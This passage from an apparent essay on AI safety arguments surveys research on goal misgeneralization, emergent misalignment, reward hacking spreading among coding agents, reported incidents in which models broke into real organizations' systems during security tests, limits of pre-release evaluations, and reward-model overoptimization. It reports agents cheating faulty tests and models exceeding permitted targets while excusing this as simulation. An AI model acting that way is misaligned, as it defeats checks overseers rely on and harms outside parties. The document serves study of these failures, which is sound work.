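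### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of a policy keeping its skill while its aim shifted. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. The levels vary, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent was a purely amortized policy, with no search.

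The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had learned something like "go right", which had earned the same reward in training as "get the coin".

The agent kept running to the right, as it had in training, but it stopped collecting coins. Whether its behaviour changed depends on whether we describe that behaviour as running to the right or as collecting coins. Both descriptions fit every training level, so nobody could have learned from the training record which one would hold later.

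Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. This can happen only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some other goal is correlated with the intended one in training but not elsewhere. They say almost every real-world problem meets both conditions, although meeting them doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the wrong goal.

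A policy can learn the wrong goal even when that goal matches the right one only imperfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

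More varied training helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The fix is easy once someone notices that the coin and the end of the level always occur together. But a large training set contains a huge number of such coincidences, and developers have to guess which ones matter.

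### Narrow training, broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. When people asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although nothing of the kind was in the fine-tuning data. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

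The often-quoted 20% rate of bad answers comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and apparently neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the flawed code mattered more than the code itself.

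Emergent misalignment is evidence that reviewing training data can fail to reveal how a model will behave. Somebody who read all 6,000 fine-tuning examples would have found bad code and no praise of Nazis, yet the fine-tuned model produced both. It is not evidence that a frozen model changes, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not produce it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers could also produce it.

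The effect is less consistent in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two, each with over 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Much smaller models can become misaligned when trained on other data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, over 40% of its answers were misaligned.

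### Villains or distance?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's internal features. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it improved the misaligned versions. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its initial training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. The misbehaviour would then spread because these characters also do other bad things.

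In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. On this account, the misaligned model still draws on its training data, but on a part that nobody meant it to use.

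Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the fine-tuning examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. When a prompt told a model to play an evil character instead, the evilness of its answers did not depend on distance in this way.

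The two accounts partly explain different things. Distance helps predict which questions will get bad answers, while persona features might explain why the answers are malicious rather than just wrong. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause unresolved because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

Li and colleagues' result gives step 3 some support, since the damage fades with distance from the fine-tuning data. However, that distance is measured between patterns of activations, and a person could easily misjudge it by going on how similar the subjects seem.

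### Cures that hide the problem

Some remedies seem to take little effort. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment they could measure. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

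Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three common remedies and found that each could leave the problem in place but harder to see. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave bad answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for the answer in the form of Python code. Models trained on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code also misbehaved when a prompt resembled code.

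In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. The trained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control with educational requests. Models trained on it had seemed aligned, but they were misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

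Bad examples in a model's context can have a similar effect without fine-tuning or any other change to the weights. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Afonin and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples of harmful medical or security advice in its context and got misaligned answers to other questions 2 to 17% of the time. These rates are lower than the worst ones after fine-tuning. Examples of insecure code had no such effect.

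### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can give each other the kind of bad examples that somebody had to supply in Afonin's experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using released models with fixed weights. Reward hacking here means cheating to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

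When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a file showing their teammates' submissions. When the file included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Vaid considers two explanations. One is that agents may take the word "accepted" as permission. In support of this, 30 of 68 lone agents with no cheat to copy cheated after reading only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The other is that the file shows agents a method that works, which may be why rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

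Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In a separate test with one cheater in the team, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

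Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

These experiments show that the rate of a forbidden behaviour can rise from 7% to 94% because of what other agents have written in a file. The agents were copying a trick to pass a test, which is mild misbehaviour, and some did it without any encouragement, so the experiments don't show a frozen model doing something entirely new.

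### Models that entered real systems

The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests at Anthropic. Each test gave a Claude model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

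In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped once it realized the mistake. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task before and during its attack, but the command to do so didn't work.

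Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Its fuller assessment in September called the behaviour misaligned. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model received during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It even treated the security scanners that installed its package as part of the exercise.

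The researchers also re-ran the model from a point just before it committed to its plan, after adding evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with the evidence, up from 11% without it, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from taking that route, though in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

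Anthropic mainly faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in ways that let them continue, and for pursuing the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

The training records give step 3 a little support. In about one in 4,000 reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, the case resembles CoinRun, because a habit that harmed nothing outside the training environment continued after the circumstances changed. But the researchers found nothing in training nearly as severe as the incident.

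### Rare on average, common in some circumstances

Models mostly behave as their training suggests. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The three incidents from the July review involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs reviewed. When Vaid's networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

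A low average can still hide a high rate in particular circumstances. If c stands for the circumstances of a run, then

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{harm}\mid c)$$

Suppose an unusual situation arises once in 100,000 runs and the model does something harmful in 80% of those cases. On average, one run in 125,000 is harmful. A model that misbehaved at random might have the same average, but the first model becomes far more dangerous if someone uses it where that situation is common.

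Anthropic's follow-up tests fit the first description better. They simulated the conditions of the incidents, using an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Still, the rate for Mythos 5 is thousands of times higher than the average from the July review, and the difference can be explained without any change in the weights.

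### Can scaling laws predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations?

Fixed behaviour with rare exceptions would be much safer if developers could tell in advance where the exceptions lie. Millidge thought that scaling laws could make this possible, at least in theory. These laws typically have the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

where L is the network's average loss, C is the training compute, and the other quantities are constants fitted to earlier networks.

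However, L is normally an average over data like the training data. If a rare kind of situation occurs one time in a million, and the loss on it rises from 2 to 10, the average rises by only 0.000008, which is too little to show up in any fitted curve.

CoinRun shows a deeper problem. On the training distribution D, the policies "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_D[R(\pi_{\text{right}})] = \mathbb{E}_D[R(\pi_{\text{coin}})]$$

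A forecast based only on training reward, however precisely measured, must therefore be the same for both policies, although they behave differently as soon as the coin moves. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs data from levels where their behavior differs, or some way of looking inside the network.

Performance on unfamiliar data is often partly predictable. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) notes that earlier studies of image classifiers found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, and it examines similar relationships between the training and test losses of language models. But in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe that individual tasks can improve, level off or get worse with scale even while the average loss falls smoothly. They trained a network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 2.0 percentage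 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Such forecasts help predict how skilled a model will be, but they don't show what it will use the skill for.

Li and colleagues' distance measure is one of several attempts to forecast behaviour directly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that correctly predicted that one unintended behaviour would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23% when the actual rate after training was 63%. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI system reads a fine-tuning dataset and estimates the probability that training on it will increase a failure such as deception. Its forecasts are well above chance but not yet reliable enough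 to guide the choice of training data.

These methods support a weaker version of Millidge's claim. Researchers can measure regularities in generalization, some of them before training. But most of the forecasts concern a known failure, and the researchers had to look at the data or the activations as well as the loss.

Forecasts of rare behaviour have done well when the situations stay similar. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly splits 7,725 harmful requests and their paraphrases, and uses estimates from 30% of them to predict the worst risks in the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to deployments with up to a thousand times more requests, but it does not cover changes in the kind of request. Such a forecast, fitted to Vaid's lone agents, could have been accurate for any number of further lone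 agents but missed what happened when agents could see each other's work.

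## Does a test before release show what the deployed system can do?

Step 4 of the safety argument is that developers know what their system can do because they oversaw its training and tested the result. This is true only if the test showed what the weights can do and the weights in use are the same ones that were tested.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They write prompts, choose tools, set a token budget and decide how many attempts to allow. Let S(φ, e) be the average success of weights φ on a task under set-up e. A team that tries a collection E of set-ups and reports the best one has measured the left-hand side of

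$$\max_{e\in E} S(\varphi,e) \;\le\; \sup_{e} S(\varphi,e)$$

The right-hand side is the best that any set-up could achieve, including set-ups nobody has invented yet. Trying one more can raise the left-hand side but can't lower it. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that these testers didn't get it to. (This holds for true averages. A team that tries fifty prompts on ten tasks and reports the luckiest one may overstate what the model can do.)

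Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its real success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 consecutive failures. A model may also do worse in a test than it would elsewhere, for example because it recognizes the test.

A model's best results can be much better than its first, even when its weights don't change. AISI, for example, got a sevenfold difference in time horizon from a bigger token budget. That experiment mainly changed one thing, as did the ones with records of earlier attempts or rewritten instructions, so none of them shows how much a user could gain by making all these changes at once.

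Evaluators often know that their testing was incomplete. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and expected that more elicitation effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR added that testing capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

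### Leaving a margin for later gains

A developer can allow for under-elicitation by acting before the measured score reaches the danger level. Let T be the score at which a capability becomes dangerous, M the measured score, and g the largest gain the developer expects before the next test. The developer should then add safeguards as soon as

$$M + g \ge T$$

If the danger level is 60%, a system that scores 45% and is expected to gain 20 points already needs the safeguards, because it could reach 65%. The expected gain, g, is hard to choose because it has to cover methods that don't exist yet.

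Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a target margin of six times in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In Davidson and colleagues' unit, one enhancement equivalent to five times the training compute fits within that margin, but two such enhancements that work independently multiply to 25 times and exceed it.

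The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers the same problem in more general terms. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to account for capability improvements after the assessment and the possibility that the tests missed some of what the model can do. They also agree to test with state-of-the-art elicitation, including the kinds of scaffolds and tools they expect people to use, and to match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model.

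The code also provides for re-testing. A signatory must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or more inference compute. For its most capable models, it must do this at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each company has to choose and defend the size of the margin, because the code doesn't set it.

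Under these rules, a test result counts only as a lower bound, so they are more cautious than step 4. They work best for a model that its developer can still withdraw. If the weights are public and a new scaffold uses up the margin, a second test will reveal the problem, but the developer can't take the copies back.

### What freezing the weights does for a test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a language model is usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed. Because the developer freezes the weights before evaluation, an outside institute can test the same model that users will get. The result stays valid until the next update, when the institute can test again.

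The safety argument is strongest on this question. Suppose a company serves frozen weights only through its own interface, caps each user's tokens at the budget the testers had, and offers the same tools. If 3,000 test runs produced no success at some dangerous task, the success rate is probably below one in a thousand. This will still be true a year later for similar requests in the same set-up, because the weights will not have changed.

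How long a customer keeps the same weights depends on the developer. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model identifiers refer to frozen snapshots, so a request for Claude Opus 4.8 will never silently go to its successor. OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names each stand for a band of capability, and the weights behind each name can change.

Even snapshots don't last long. Anthropic released seven Opus models in roughly fifteen months and retired Opus 4.1 less than a year after its release. A customer of a "frozen" service therefore uses a series of models, each of which needs its own test.

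### Customers and other companies also change weights

A developer can leave its own weights alone and still let customers change how the model behaves. The most popular method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to the large tables of numbers inside a network. If W is one of these tables, the customized model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a narrow side of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

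Google lets businesses customize its Gemini models in this way, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer. The article compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can make small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. But a small change in training can have broad effects on behaviour, as the experiments with insecure code showed. Testing the original model therefore provides little evidence of how it will behave with an adapter that a customer trains six months later.

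Companies can change a model much more when its weights are public. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with reinforcement learning. Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins* reports that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 went into the original model, and that Cursor's Lee Robinson called the two models' performance "very different". Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Moonshot's own tests could not have shown what either product can do.

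OpenAI tried to allow for such changes before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested them. This gives a much better lower bound than testing only the released version, although that bound still depends on the training methods and data the researchers had.

### Retraining on what users do

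Cursor has also cut the time between updates of its Tab model to a few hours. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor records which suggestions people accept or reject and trains new versions on those choices. It says this differs from the usual practice among language model providers.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, a full coding agent. Software on the user's computer turns interactions into a training signal, which Cursor uses to train a new checkpoint every five hours. Cursor prefers real users to simulated ones because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

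Each of these checkpoints is frozen while it is in use, so step 1 of the safety argument still holds for each one. But at that rate there would be 144 checkpoints in 30 days. An automatic test could check them all, but by the time an outside team finished a three-week assessment of one checkpoint, there would be about 100 newer ones.

### Memory modules that update during use

Other designs change weights while the model is reading. Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a language model. The memory's contents are its weights, and it updates them roughly as follows:

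1. The model turns each new piece of text into a key and a value, which are two lists of numbers. The key works like a label and the value like the thing to remember.
2. The memory network tries to produce the value from the key. The squared error measures how surprising the text was.
3. The memory's weights move in the direction that reduces the error, so surprising text changes them most.
4. Before reading the next segment, the model runs a query through the memory and places the result in front of the new text.

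Write θ for the memory's weights, and k and v for the key and value at step t. The update is

$$m_t = \beta_t\, m_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \left\| M_\theta(k_t) - v_t \right\|^2, \qquad \theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_{t-1} + m_t$$

where the gradient is taken at the old weights. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, β sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much the memory forgets.

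Suppose a memory multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 0, and has to return 4 for the key 1. With a learning rate of 0.25 and no carry-over or forgetting, the weight moves to 2 after the first reading and to 3 after the second. If the memory had already returned 4, the weight would not have moved.

Ordinary training sets the rest of the model, including the parts that choose the keys and the rates. Developers can therefore oversee how a Titans model learns, but not what it will later learn from a user's documents.

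Hope, a follow-up design from Google, extends the idea to more of the network. It replaces some normally frozen parts with a chain of blocks, some of which update after every short stretch of text and others after longer stretches. This should protect older knowledge from being overwritten.

In one test, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other from text in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost most of its ability in the first language after reading about the second. A version with three speeds of memory did almost as well as it would have on one language alone. For this experiment, the researchers converted an existing Llama model and trained it further on 15 billion tokens.

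The versions of Hope trained from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models. The roboticist Chris Paxton wrote that the design seemed far from useful for anything beyond toy tasks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes the model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the work behind Hope, also doubted that it would be enough.

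### Test-time training and Doc-to-LoRA

Titans and Hope belong to a wider family of methods called test-time training, in which a model takes training steps on its input. In one recent version, the model reads a chunk of text, adjusts some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers to predict that text better, and goes on to the next chunk. This stores part of what it has read in its weights, so it does not have to keep every earlier token available.

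Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method, uses a second network to read a document and output new weights for the language model as a LoRA adapter. This takes one pass, with no optimization on the document. With the adapter attached, the language model can answer questions about the document without having it in context. The second network learned to do this from many earlier documents, so it amortizes fine-tuning. An amortized system can therefore be built to change its own weights.

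How well an earlier test holds up after such changes depends largely on whether the operator keeps them. If the operator discards the altered weights at the end of each session, the next session starts from the tested state, and the memory works much like a long context. Testers still have to try long sessions, but they can reproduce them. If the operator keeps the changes, later sessions no longer start from the tested state, and each customer may eventually have a different model.

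### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have a good reason for asking. The assistant learns that giving way usually satisfies people, so it refuses less often. After six months, without any attack on the system, the original safety report no longer describes it accurately.

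The system's safety training offers no special protection, because the same weights store both its skills and its restraint. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new, and this can include the learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nobody knows how to reliably delete a harmful pattern from the weights, whereas a harmful note in a memory file can be deleted directly.

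Slow change is hard to detect by comparing each version with the one before. Suppose an assistant complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and each update multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.02. The first update raises the rate to about 1.02%, too small a change for any practical test to detect. After 144 updates, a month's worth at Cursor's pace, the rate is about 15%. Comparing the latest version with the one that originally passed would easily reveal the change.

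One of the Oxford proposals works on this principle. Regulators could require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance D of the version they evaluated, with a new evaluation whenever

$$D(\varphi_t, \varphi_0) > \delta$$

where φ₀ are the tested weights, φₜ the current ones, and δ the permitted drift. The choice of D matters a great deal. A LoRA adapter can be tiny compared with the model and still change its answers, so a limit on how far the numbers move could miss what people care about. Measuring behaviour instead requires the right test questions, and the poisonous fish recipes in the previous section show how easily an ordinary set of questions can miss a problem.

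The other proposals are to log what a model learns, to keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and to replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring. A drawback of frequent testing is that a model that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests. The computer scientist Yejin Choi made the related point at Davos in January 2026 that a model that keeps learning mixes training and testing, which machine learning students are taught is almost a sin.

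Researchers could also check inside the network after each update to see whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. If they had identified 50 features that produce refusals, they could check those instead of trying to sample every possible prompt. But current methods mostly describe a fixed network, and nobody has mature tools for tracking such features through continued learning.

### What developers had in service by late 2026

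In January 2026, both the Oxford group and Transformer described leading models as frozen once deployed. When a chatbot built on such a model recalls a user's name, it looks the name up in stored text. Public accounts from later that year describe snapshots, replaceable checkpoints and frequent retraining, but no leading developer appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps weight changes from each conversation. Developers have made more progress in retraining models on deployment data, and Cursor's products are the clearest example.

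Some people at the leading companies expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. One practical reason for delay is that a company can answer many users' requests together when they share the same weights, and loses much of that efficiency if each user has a separate version. Another is that business customers value consistency. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says AI today relies on static weights to build trust, because people expect what worked yesterday to work today.

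Developers may also decide that they don't need weight updates. Dwarkesh Patel describes this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before arguing that the labs are discarding their most valuable data. If people need about six months on the job to become productive, a model with a long enough context could perhaps hold six months of experience and learn from it without changing its weights. Byrnes would disagree about how much it could learn that way. If this view is right, the weights can stay frozen, but testers will have to find out what a model can do after reading six months of material, which they can't learn from a short test.

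### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, some developers began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late, because companies use models internally long before releasing them, and that much of the risk depends on the monitoring and rules around a model. Its main example is an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much too early in development for a test of the final checkpoint to catch it.

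Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Under the terms reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need approval to publish.

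OpenAI followed in November with a safety agreement with four organizations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine, including whether training rewards models for subverting oversight and whether models subvert it during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

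This kind of access is meant to make step 4 true by letting evaluators see the training as well as its result. How far it succeeds depends on what they can see and publish. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

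Even with full access, people would not be able to read all the material. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The timing of assessments is also starting to change. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a one-month window. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Repeated testing suits systems that change between releases better than a single test before launch, provided the tests are frequent enough to keep up with the changes.

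## Is a trained policy easier to keep safe than a system that searches?

Even if a released system can't become more capable, it may not be safe, because its capabilities could be fixed at a dangerous level. The harm it causes can also increase while the model stays the same, for example if more people use it or a company connects it to a payment system that it couldn't reach during testing.

A trained policy could still be easier to keep safe than a system that searches. This depends on how each behaves when the score is faulty, what people have to specify, how much of each system's working they can read, and whether they can weaken it by giving it less compute.

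### Optimizing against a faulty score

People rarely have an exact measure of what they want. Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and a system that searches hard enough for high scores will find answers that exploit them. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the reward model's training data, it may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

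A developer can apply a reward model during training, through reinforcement learning, or during use, by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared the two methods. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights was used in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller, imperfect reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model's answers against the imperfect scores with each method and checked the results with the gold model.

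With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization against the imperfect score continued. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where R is the gain in gold score, α reflects the early improvement and β the later damage. Each method has its own values of α and β. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

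An invented example is best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more divergence from the original policy than best-of-n did, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because a policy can drift from the original in ways unrelated to the reward. At equal scores from the imperfect reward model, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early.

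Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the average gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of human comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit and may exploit errors in the score.

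The limit assumes normally distributed rewards, but it applies however the developer optimizes the policy. In experiments, the best achievable gain followed the predicted pattern for both best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies by reinforcement learning, and they too used a large reward model in place of people.

Moving optimization from use into training therefore doesn't remove the problem of a faulty score, but it changes who can correct the result. An operator who notices that best-of-n is producing bad answers can lower n. After reinforcement learning, the errors are in the weights, and even a single answer can contain them. But the developer can compare saved versions of the policy using fresh human judgements and release one from before quality began to fall. A one-pass policy won't exploit the score any further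 in use, unless somebody adds a search that uses the same reward model.

### What people have to specify

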